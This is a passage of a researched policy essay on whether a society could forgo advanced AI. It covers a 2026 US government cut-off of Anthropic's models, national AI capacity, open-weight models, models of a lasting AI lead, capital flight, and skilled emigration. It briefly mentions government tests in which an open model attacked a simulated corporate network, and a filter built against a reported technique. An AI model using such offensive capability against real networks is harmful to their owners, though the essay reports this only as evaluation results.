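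Americans regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit Mythos's foreign partners. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

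The concessions came from an American company, and the United States asked nothing of foreign governments, so this was not leverage over other countries in the usual sense. But foreign governments learned that Washington could cut them off within hours, whether or not they were allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The shutdown also hurt American customers, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. If AI companies learn to sort users by nationality, a future cut-off could spare Americans and last longer.

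### Building AI at home

A country could protect itself by building its own AI, but the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Their rivalry at least gives other countries a second supplier.

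Governments elsewhere have spent heavily to catch up. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has produced its own family of models, but it still relies on American chips and accepted limits on cooperation with China to get them. The European Union is planning "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while a single American site, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. A frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. About 70% of the national projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

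The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months. A society that tries to keep up with the frontier must therefore spend more every year, while one that keeps existing models and forgoes only more powerful ones can supply itself for less and less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic facility able to run capable models for government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

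Independence is therefore a matter of degree, as two researchers at the consultancy Accenture, Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue. In their model, a government chooses how open to be to foreign AI, from 0 (isolation) to 1. More openness brings knowledge and talent, with diminishing returns, but each step also adds the same amount of exposure to foreign pressure. Solving their equations gives the best level as

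*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* / (*λp*) − 1/*k*

where *α* is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, *g* and *k* set the size of the benefits, *p* is the exposure each step adds, and *λ* is how much the government minds the risk. An event like the June directive raises a government's estimate of *p* and so lowers *O*. Complete isolation is best only if even the first step adds more risk than benefit. The model leaves out any value people might place on living without AI, which is the main reason a society would choose restraint.

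### Downloaded models as a hedge

A country that can't train a leading model can still download one, because several companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of their models. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the United States, argues that these models appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. This is true of a copy that a country already has and can run itself, but running one can take a lot of hardware. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3 model, and most countries would have to import or smuggle them.

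Downloaded models also tend to be somewhat behind the leading ones. When British and American government testers set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network in July 2026, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Such a gap matters less for work like translating documents, since a model that does this well today will still do so in ten years. But a model that defends a bank has to keep up with whatever attackers are using.

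New open models may also stop becoming available. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are becoming less willing to publish their models. Woodward and Rogoyski say the Chinese government could restrict future models, for example if attackers used Chinese AI against Chinese interests. But when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scheduled the full weights for publication that same month. The model scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for the previous best open model.

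American companies use Chinese models too. Two US House committees began investigating this in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The investigation covers risks to national security, cybersecurity and the economy. In July the committees' Republican chairs also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. They acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese open models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise, according to the letter as quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Earlier that month, after reports that the US government might restrict access to such models, a group writing for 179 founders and companies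 urged it to keep them available to American developers.

China could not switch off a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own machines, so such companies are less exposed than Anthropic's foreign customers were in June. But a company that has built its products around such a model may want the next version, which the developer may not publish. American restrictions could also make Chinese models a less reliable backup for other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Washington will control both options if it decides which Chinese models its allies may use as well as who may use American ones. They advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and keep enough computers to run them.

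### Would the gap become permanent?

A society might accept some dependence for a while if it expected its partner's lead to fade. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would last. The advantage is decisive when the leader's gains from AI pay for more AI, and the gap widens faster than the follower can close it by copying and investing.

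The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. If hardware is plentiful and a lead in quality does not feed itself directly, the gap keeps growing when

*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z

Here *β* is how strongly wider use improves the AI, *ρ* is how strongly improvements in the AI widen its use, and the two *λ*s are the rates at which leads in quality and use fade. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year. The gap widens because the product of *β* and *ρ* (0.81) is greater than the product of the two *λ*s (0.04). In another, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and the leads fade at 0.25. The follower catches up because the first product (0.005) is now less than the second (0.0625).

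Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Of these extreme cases, 96% included an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the number that controls self-improvement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 and counted any value above zero as an intelligence explosion, so about five runs in eight assumed an explosion from the start. The gap reached 100-fold in nearly four-fifths of those runs but in only about one in twenty of the others. The result depends mostly on whether an intelligence explosion occurs, which is an input to the model rather than a prediction.

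There are other reasons to doubt that a lead would last. The model keeps the rate of copying fixed, but copying might speed up when the gap is wide and there is more to copy. The baseline model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely, although Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage remains possible even if it cannot. For a society that forgoes advanced AI, the model's biggest omission is trade. It has only one good, so there is no comparative advantage, and the follower cannot get richer by selling minerals or buying the leader's medicines.

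On the other hand, Sytsma's follower is trying to catch up, while a society that refuses AI gives up much of the copying that would otherwise close the gap. Trade could still make it richer, but with a 100-fold gap, it would depend on that trade far more than its partner would.

A society that forgoes advanced AI could also find it hard to change course later. Leicht points out that South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a time and then successfully opened up to world markets, but they had been growing faster than the rest of the world. A society without advanced AI would probably have been growing more slowly.

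## Does capital leave societies that restrain technology?

A saver who invests 100 at 5% a year has about 265 after 20 years. At 15%, the same 100 becomes about 1,640. If a forgone technology raised returns abroad to 15% while returns at home stayed at 5%, people who kept their savings at home for 20 years would end up with less than a fifth of what they could have had by investing abroad.

Not all the capital would leave, because returns fall in the society that receives capital and rise in the one that loses it. An extra machine adds less when there are no extra workers to use it. Suppose two societies have equal populations and equal capital, and a new technology doubles what one of them can produce. In both, 40% of output goes to the owners of capital and 60% to workers. If capital moves freely until it earns the same everywhere, the standard model predicts that the society with the technology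 will end up with 2^(1/(1 − 0.4)), or about 3.2, times as much capital per worker as the other.

| In the restraining society | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at home | 100 | 48 |
| Production at home | 100 | 75 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 45 |
| Capital owners' income, including from abroad | 40 | 62 |
| Total income | 100 | 107 |

About half the capital leaves and wages fall by a quarter, but its owners earn so much more abroad that the society's total income rises. Workers would therefore have more reason than investors to want the ban lifted.

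### What keeps capital at home

In practice, capital moves much less freely between countries than simple economic theory predicts. In 1990 the economist Robert Lucas calculated that if India and the United States differed only in capital per worker, an investment in India should earn about 58 times as much as one in the United States. Yet little American capital went to India, a puzzle economists call the Lucas paradox.

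One explanation for why little capital flows from rich to poor countries is that poor countries often have weak courts and insecure property rights. Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych, in *Why doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?*, found that weak institutions were the most important factor between 1970 and 2000, and that raising Peru's institutions to Australia's level would quadruple foreign investment there. The 2003 draft by Alfaro and colleagues also pointed to education and investors' limited knowledge of distant countries. Akhtar (2015), in *Essay on Determinants of Capital Inflows*, notes that Lucas rejected political risk as the cause because many poor countries had once been colonies under rich countries' laws, and that later studies disagree sharply.

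If weak institutions are what keep capital out of some countries, they would give a restraining society little protection, because an advanced partner would probably be rich and have reliable courts. Home bias, the tendency of investors to favour companies in their own country, would help more. Fear that the partner might seize foreign property would also help more, but only if the gap in returns were small. If investments earn 5% at home and 6% abroad, a 1% yearly chance of losing everything invested abroad would cancel the advantage. If they earn 15% abroad, the chance would have to be almost 9%.

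### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the winners receive new bitcoins. China banned mining in June 2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation. Its share of the world's mining power had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to data gathered at Cambridge University (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

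The ban took effect quickly. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the network's total computing power fell by 38% in June and that China's recorded share was zero in July and August. Between April and August, the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. Part of this increase was automatic, because switching off Chinese machines raised every other country's share. But mining power in the United States also grew, by 63% between June and August, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and by December the network had almost fully recovered.

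Then China's recorded share jumped from zero to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many had probably never stopped and had made their computers appear to be abroad. The exodus was therefore smaller than the summer's figures suggested. In January 2022, when the Cambridge series ends, China's share was 21%, a little under half its share before the ban. These figures are approximate because they come from a sample covering about a third of the network, according to the Centre's *Methodology*.

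Mining has continued in China ever since. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) put China's share of global mining at 14% in October 2025 and quoted another estimate of 15–20%. A miner in Xinjiang, in the far west, told Reuters that the region produced a lot of electricity it could not send elsewhere. By mid-2026 China's share had fallen to 12.2%, still the third largest in the world. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes the past year's decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. China still allows companies to make and sell mining machines.

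Much of the mining industry left China within months, but this put little pressure on the government to lift the ban, because mining was a tiny part of the economy and the government had wanted it gone. The ban has fallen short mainly because some miners stayed.

### Why environmental rules move less industry

Strict environmental rules drive some factories to countries with laxer ones, as the pollution haven hypothesis predicts, but factories have responded far less than bitcoin miners did. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. When an industry's pollution control costs rose by 1%, American net imports in that industry rose by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. Pollution control costs roughly doubled relative to output over the period, but the increase accounted for only about a tenth of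 the growth in trade for the average industry.

Investment responds modestly too. The OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* studied 3,364 manufacturers in 24 rich countries between 1995 and 2008. When energy at home became 1% more expensive relative to China, these firms held about 0.5% more assets abroad. On that basis, a carbon tax of $55 a tonne would raise the share of their assets held abroad by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27%. Saussay and Sato's *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location* found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two countries increased cross-border acquisitions by 3.2%. The OECD study found no clear sign that firms brought assets home when domestic energy prices fell, so a society that repealed a ban might not get its capital back.

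Mobility explains much of the difference. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2004) reports that a 1% rise in pollution costs increased American net imports by 0.32% in the most mobile industries, but by only 0.04% in the least mobile. The cost of buildings mattered most. A cement works is expensive to build and cement is expensive to transport, so the works stays near its customers. Bitcoin miners deliver their product over the internet, and many already moved their machines across China every year to use cheap hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese Bitcoin mining rose from 15% to 61% during the rainy season.

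The size of the cost also matters, though the evidence for this is less direct. Pollution control cost American manufacturers only about 1% of what they spent on materials, while a ban removes the entire legal return. Ederington and colleagues found that heavily polluting industries were no more sensitive to rising costs than others, partly because they were harder to move, but none of them faced anything like a ban. The kind of cost may also matter. In the theoretical model in *Costly Pollution Abatement, Competitiveness, and Plant Location Decisions* (Markusen, 1996), rules that raise the cost of running a factory move much more production than rules that raise the cost of equipping one.

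These findings suggest that capital flight depends heavily on which technology a society forgoes. Farmland can't leave a country that bans genetically modified crops, but AI chips are easy to ship and can serve customers almost anywhere, so a ban on AI would be more like the mining ban. Even immobile capital can leave slowly if owners stop replacing what wears out and invest the money abroad. If a factory wears out by 5% a year and is never repaired, 36% of it is left after 20 years.

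### Can a government stop the money leaving?

Capital controls are legal limits on moving money across a border. If money could move freely in and out of China, interest rates on its currency would be almost the same inside and outside the country, because savers would move their money to wherever the rate was higher. *The Efficacy of China's Capital Controls* found large and lasting gaps between the two rates, so the controls worked, although some money got through.

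Much of the capital that evades controls leaves through trade. A company that wants to move $500,000 abroad can agree to pay $1.5 million for a machine worth $1 million, and have the seller put the difference in a foreign account. *Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion* (2021) found signs of false reporting in trade between mainland China and Hong Kong, especially for goods where the risk of being caught was low. Other shipments were real but served only to get round the controls. VoxChina's *Currency Carry Trade by Trucks* describes goods that left Shenzhen for Hong Kong in the morning and came back the same evening.

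Governments can respond with heavier penalties and more inspections, but honest traders then face delays and paperwork too. The NBER's *Exchange Controls And International Trade* reports that a one-standard-deviation tightening of currency controls reduced trade as much as an 11-percentage-point rise in tariffs. This would be expensive for a society that relies on imports for goods it has chosen not to make.

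China's capital controls worked when the differences in returns were fairly ordinary. If savings earned 5% a year at home and 15% abroad, people would have a much stronger incentive to evade the controls. Someone who lost a fifth of their savings moving them abroad would, after about two and a half years, have as much as if they had left them at home.

### Owning part of the advanced economy

A restraining society could instead let its citizens invest their savings abroad and live partly on the returns. In the case where its income grows from 100 to 181 in 30 years while its partner's grows from 100 to 1,745, citizens who owned 5% of the partner's capital would be collecting about 35 a year by the end, if capital received 40% of the partner's income. This would raise the society's income to 216 and lower the ratio of the partner's income to its own from 9.6 to 7.9.

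This is a large holding for a small society, but a plausible one, since Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The society would have to buy early, though, because share prices rise once other investors expect the technology to succeed.

A society that invests its savings in companies developing a technology it rejects would help pay for that technology. Buying new shares gives a company money directly, while buying existing shares from another investor helps less, by supporting the share price and making it easier for the company to raise money later. Other investors might have supplied the money anyway, so a small society's refusal to invest might not slow the technology much. But citizens whose pensions depend on AI companies could become less willing to support limits on AI, at home or abroad. Norway has faced a similar conflict. In November 2025 its parliament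 suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund during a review of the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

Income from foreign investments also depends on the partner's government, which could tax dividends, change the law on ownership or freeze the assets, as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. In the example, a freeze would cost the society 16% of its income. Spreading the holdings across several countries would reduce the risk, unless only one of them led in the technology.

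### Capital flight when machines replace labour

The number of workers abroad normally limits how much capital can profitably leave. Machines that could do those workers' jobs would remove much of this limit.

In the example at the start of this section, about half the capital left when the partner became twice as productive. Now suppose that machines do most of the partner's work, so that capital receives 80% of the partner's income instead of 40%, while the restraining society uses the same production methods as before. About 88% of the restraining society's capital would leave, and production and wages at home would fall by 57%. Capital owners' income would rise from 40 to 141 and the society's total income from 100 to 167, but most of its people could be much poorer.

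The model exaggerates how much capital would leave, because houses, roads and clinics have to be near the people who use them. But investors are already moving money towards AI. Philpot reports that publicly listed bitcoin mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. Many of them can convert their existing sites, but in a country that banned AI, they would have to build abroad.

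Foreign shares would also matter more if capital received 80% of the partner's income. The society's 5% holding would then bring in about 70 a year and narrow the income gap to a factor of 6.7, but a freeze on those shares would cost the society 28% of its income.

The government could use this income to protect workers from the costs of restraint. In the example, a tax of about a third of the owners' gains would replace all the lost wages. But the government would have to tax people whose wealth was already abroad and who could move there too.

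## Does losing skilled people matter once machines do cognitive work?

When a doctor emigrates, the country loses the treatment that doctor would have given and the training it paid for, whereas someone who moves savings abroad can stay and keep working. The harm from emigration depends on how much of the country's output comes from human work. Advanced AI could sharply reduce that share in a society that uses it while leaving it unchanged in one that does not.

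### The exodus from East Germany

About 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven of the 1950 population, left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. Shortly before the Berlin Wall went up, Time reported that the country had lost more than 16,000 engineers, 16,500 schoolteachers, 912 university teachers and 5,107 doctors, dentists and vets in about six years. At one hydraulics plant in Saxony, 17 senior engineers left together and took the blueprints.

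Walter Ulbricht, the East German communist leader, put the cost of the migration and other Western activity in Berlin at a billion marks a year. Time magazine blamed the closure of the country's aircraft industry on a labour shortage, although the Soviet Union had also declined to buy its airliner. Two-thirds of the refugees were workers and farmers, but skilled professionals such as surgeons take much longer to replace than farmhands.

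People also left in response to particular policies. In 1958 the party pressed lecturers to teach its line and threatened to abolish private medical practice. Within eight months 813 doctors, 2,393 teachers and about 200 professors had left, according to Time's *All Is Forgiven*. The party leadership soon promised doctors better treatment. Professionals who can easily leave have something close to a veto over rules that fall mainly on them, so a government might weaken a ban on a technology even if most citizens were content with it.

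The *Report by the Commission on Questions Concerning Republikflucht* (1956), an internal inquiry into "flight from the republic" for the Politburo of the SED, East Germany's ruling party, blamed West German recruiters but conceded that poor political and economic conditions at home contributed. Its remedies included better leisure activities and more magazines.

### Who leaves an egalitarian community

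East Germans were leaving both a poorer country and a dictatorship, so the effect of any one rule is hard to isolate. It is easier to isolate in Israel's kibbutzim, whose members traditionally shared their income equally. Anyone who disliked the arrangement could move to a town with the same language and laws.

When a kibbutz shares income equally, the members who could earn the most elsewhere give up the most by staying. The economist Ran Abramitzky followed individuals from Israel's 1983 census to its 1995 census and found that those who left kibbutzim were better educated and had more skilled jobs than those who stayed. People who joined tended to have earned less beforehand than similar people who did not join.

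Abramitzky's *The Limits of Equality* also used a financial crisis in the late 1980s that hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more of their equality. Members own no private property, so they forfeit their share of the common wealth when they leave. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". Ideology also kept members from leaving, but its hold was weaker on those born on a kibbutz than on the founders. A review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* cautions against generalising from the data on leavers, since they cover only 12 years of a much longer history.

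A society that forgoes a technology could copy the kibbutz by giving each citizen a share in a national investment fund and cancelling the share if they emigrate. In the earlier example of a society that owned 5% of its partner's capital, the holding supplied 16% of national income. Losing that much would do little to deter someone who could earn eight times as much abroad.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

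From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the effects of the two losses. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run, whereas losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others.

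In a summary for the LSE, Waldinger noted that science now relies far more on expensive equipment, so the comparison might come out differently today. It would in a laboratory where AI did the research, because the equipment would also be doing the scientists' work. A society without advanced AI would still be much like 1930s Germany in this respect, where a department could rebuild a laboratory faster than it could replace a great physicist.

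### When research moves but researchers stay

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists obtain these cells by destroying embryos. The research remained legal, and the funding limits lasted until March 2009.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared citations to the founding papers of stem cell research with citations in RNA interference, a young branch of genetics that the policy did not affect. American output fell 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came from elite universities, which found other funding, and from Americans working with foreign partners.

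In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found no significant effect on the American total over the decade. The two results are compatible because researchers published only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so an early dip barely affects a total of 1,847. The paper also compared countries by how strictly they regulated the research.

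| Share of the world's papers | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (limits on federal money) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with tight rules, such as Germany and Japan | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Countries with permissive rules, such as Britain and Israel | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The tightly regulated countries, most of which made the research illegal, had less than half the share of it that their record in related fields would predict. Their rules limited the work at home, but scientists elsewhere took it up. Some in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. American states replaced much of the missing federal money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from permissive countries.

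American stem-cell scientists mostly stayed in the country. A survey by Aaron Levine, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that they were more likely to have received job offers than biomedical scientists in less contentious fields. But publication records show only a brief, statistically uncertain rise in moves abroad around 2003. More of the scientists moved to California after its voters approved $3 billion for the research in 2004. Scientists in a country with no permissive region would not have had that option.

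Researchers often say they might leave a country but then stay. In *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, a study centred on the Netherlands, 46% of scientists who worked with animals said they would consider moving themselves or their research if their work became illegal where they were. Many of the others said they would collaborate with institutes abroad instead. Scientists who do this can take part in forbidden research without emigrating, so a government that counts only emigrants will underestimate how much research has moved abroad.

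The American funding cuts of 2025 produced a similar gap between how many scientists intended to leave and how many did. *Before the Exodus?*, a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists, found that the share who expected to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points in six months. The think tank ITIF (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, in which 13% said their labs had lost people to other countries because of the funding changes. Times Higher Education's *'Very difficult moment' prompts flight of US scientists to China* reported that at least 85 US-based scientists had taken full-time posts in China since the start of 2024.

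These figures cover scientists in all fields, mostly biologists. AI researchers would probably leave in larger numbers if their country banned advanced AI, because a ban would end their field at home, whereas the 2025 cuts only made biology harder to fund. The country would have little use for their main skill, so losing them might not reduce its output much. But they would help its partner pull further ahead, at least until machines could do their research too.

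### When emigration helps the country left behind

Many economists think governments worry too much about brain drain. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that could separate the effects of skilled emigration from its causes. Between 2000 and 2006, when the United States was offering more visas to foreign nurses, about 27,000 Filipino nurses moved there, but about 114,000 new nurses qualified in the Philippines. Enrolment in nursing courses rose and fell with the number of visas. Many people trained in the hope of leaving and then stayed, so the country ended up with more nurses.

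Emigrants also send money home, part of which pays for schooling, and some emigrants return with new skills. Across 53 African countries, the emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce their numbers at home.

Emigration also causes losses, especially early on. As graduates left the eastern European countries that had joined the European Union, labour costs for firms at home rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, though the effect faded as firms adjusted. Batista and colleagues expect the direct loss of skill to matter most when people leave small countries or flee repression, because such emigrants are less likely to invest at home. That describes East Germany well, but it would describe a society that forgoes technologies only if that society were small or treated its emigrants as traitors.

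Ties with emigrants can raise a country's income, but they could also weaken support for its ban on a technology. When changes in mobility laws led 1% more people to emigrate from a European country, patent applications in that country rose by 0.64% over the next two years as knowledge flowed back. Emigrants can also influence attitudes at home. After a programme helped Cape Verdean immigrants in Portugal to integrate, their closest contacts in Cape Verde voted more and became more supportive of equality between husbands and wives. Similarly, an engineer who returns from a more advanced society may bring back both valuable skills and the belief that the ban is pointless.

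### What the loss costs in an automated economy

A simple approximation gives the immediate effect of emigration on output:

fall in output ≈ labour's share of income × share of effective labour lost

Effective labour is the number of workers weighted by earnings, so if the 5% of workers who leave earn twice the average, the society loses 10% of its effective labour. The table applies a standard production function to a case in which 10% of workers leave, those workers are of average skill, and capital stays behind.

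| Labour's share of income | Fall in total output | Rise in output per remaining worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 10.5% |

Labour's share of income is about 0.6 in many rich countries today. If it fell to 0.05 because machines did nearly everything, losing a tenth of the workforce would hardly reduce total output. If income were divided equally, the people who stayed would be better off, because fewer people would share the output of the same machines.

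Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sets out a model in which labour's share falls towards zero. People or computers can do any kind of work, and the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power assigned to the task, and *α* is the computing power needed to match one person. AGI makes *α* finite for every task, and total computing power then grows without limit.

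Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if growth would stall without more of it, as with producing food and energy. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, because the economy can keep growing without more of it. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people could not keep pace with everything else. People may keep some of the supplementary work. An hour of anyone's labour is then worth at most the computing power it saves, and if computers have a part in every task, labour's share of income is

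*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is now all the computing power in the economy and *H* is the computing power it would take to replace everyone.

Labour's share of income could take a while to shrink. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, replacing eight billion people would take roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations a second. Computing power would have to double 20 to 28 times before labour's share fell to 5%. The share would fall sooner if software could do a person's job with much less computation than a brain uses.

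The low figure applies only to the society that automates. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working in a world with AGI, "we would not be missed". A society that forgoes advanced AI still depends on human labour, so losing a tenth of its workers would reduce its output by about 6%, much as it would today. A society that keeps its existing automation and forgoes only more powerful systems would fall somewhere in between.

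### How strong would the pull of wages be?

Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall after AGI. If a group of workers moved into a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as people did before. If that were more than they had been adding to output outside the zone, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already arrange production efficiently. Total wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as they were before AGI.

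A society that forgoes AGI is a zone of this kind. By the same reasoning, its workers could keep their old standard of living, and as a group they would earn at least as much if they left. The reasoning fails if the zone has to compete with data centres that can pay more for land or energy, though Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

It is less clear how much more people could earn by leaving. In Restrepo's basic model, wages level off while output keeps growing, so the income gap widens much further than the wage gap. In a second version, computers also do science and wages rise with knowledge, though more slowly than output.

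The pull on skilled workers may be strongest before full automation. If new algorithms automate jobs in sudden steps, people whose work machines cannot yet do earn much higher wages for a time. An advanced partner might pay electricians or surgeons enormous salaries for a few years and then stop needing them. A society that gave up AI would therefore risk losing these people soon afterward, while its partner was bidding for them.

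Able members left kibbutzim because employers outside paid extra for ability. If machines outperformed people at every job, ability would earn little extra abroad, and different people would have reason to leave. They might be sick people seeking better medicine or young people who liked the way of life elsewhere. Brain gain would shrink too, because people would have less reason to train as nurses in the hope of emigrating if other countries no longer hired nurses.

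### Would the advanced partner admit them?

An advanced partner also has less economic reason to let people in. If immigration raised its population by 10% before anyone built more machines, and labour's share of income were 0.6, output would rise by about 6% and average income would fall by about 4%. With a labour share of 0.05, output would rise by only 0.5% and average income would fall by about 9%. Citizens of an automated economy would live largely on dividends or public payments, so they might see a newcomer mainly as one more person to share that money with.

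The partner could still afford to admit emigrants. In an economy growing at 10% a year, average income would return to its old level within a year. Governments also admit people for reasons unrelated to work. West Germany regarded East Germans as its own citizens. Another partner might admit emigrants because its citizens have relatives across the border, or because it wants to embarrass the society that refused AI.

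If the partner closed its borders, the restraining society would keep even the people who wanted to leave, but only for as long as the partner's policy lasted. The partner could also threaten to admit everyone under 30 unless the society dropped its ban.

### What a society would still lose

Some of the harm from emigration does not depend on wages, such as the damage to a government's legitimacy. A government that forbids a technology usually claims that its people are better off without it, and a queue at the border is evidence against that claim. In 1960, 3,933 members of East Germany's ruling party left, which humiliated the party even though the loss of workers was trivial. Emigration can also strengthen the ban, because those who stay are on average more committed to it. A community that loses a few dissenters each year may become more united, as long as enough people remain to run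 it.

The age of those who leave also matters. About half of the people who left East Germany in 1961 were under 25, according to figures in German History in Documents and Images. If a society has 100 workers for every 40 pensioners and a fifth of the workers leave, the number of workers per pensioner falls from 2.5 to 2. An automated economy could replace the lost workers with machines, but a society that had forgone those machines would need the workers to care for its old people.

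A society that bans advanced AI needs specialists who can recognise a hidden data centre, test whether an imported scanner contains a forbidden model, and keep older software running safely. If it had 200 such people and 50 left, national output would hardly change, but the ban might become unenforceable. Germany faces a mild version of this problem. It closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 but still needs people who understand reactors, to dismantle its own and to judge the safety of those in neighbouring countries.

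The people best able to police a ban are often those whose careers it ended, so they have more reason to leave than most. A government could keep some of them by paying them well or by letting them study foreign systems under supervision. But supervised research would preserve the knowledge needed to build the banned technology.

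## What does it cost to stop people leaving?

A government that loses people because of a ban can relax the ban or make leaving harder. The mildest way to make leaving harder is to take money or property from those who go. The United States taxes the unrealised gains of rich people who give up their citizenship, and Cuba used to confiscate emigrants' homes. Other governments take away the passports of particular people, or make everyone apply for an exit visa that officials can refuse. The harshest governments close the border and punish anyone who tries to cross it. East Germany did this, and Tokugawa Japan made travel abroad a capital offence.

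Exit restrictions are common in autocracies but rare in democracies. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (Lueders 2025) cites data from V-Dem, a project that rates political systems, in which 79% of autocracies put at least some limits on foreign travel, compared with 4% of democracies. Between 30% and 45% of autocracies require exit visas. A democracy that restricted exit to protect a technology ban would have few democratic examples to follow.

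A fixed exit charge also deters people less as the income gap with other countries widens. Suppose someone who earns $20,000 a year must pay $100,000 to leave. If incomes abroad are twice as high, the extra income covers the charge in five years. If they are 9.6 times as high, it takes about seven months. The government then has to keep raising the charge or use force.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm, party or state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change things (voice), for example by complaining, voting or protesting. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

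Hirschman thought leaving ("exit") usually weakens complaint ("voice") because the first people to leave are often those who would have complained most effectively. Nigeria's railway, for example, stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. Its most demanding customers switched to trucks, and managers who could rely on public money were little affected by the loss.

If this is right, a government with an unpopular ban can benefit from an open border, because engineers who want the technology leave instead of campaigning for it. Closing the border keeps the engineers in the country, but they still resent the ban. Some governments try to avoid this problem by letting only troublemakers leave.

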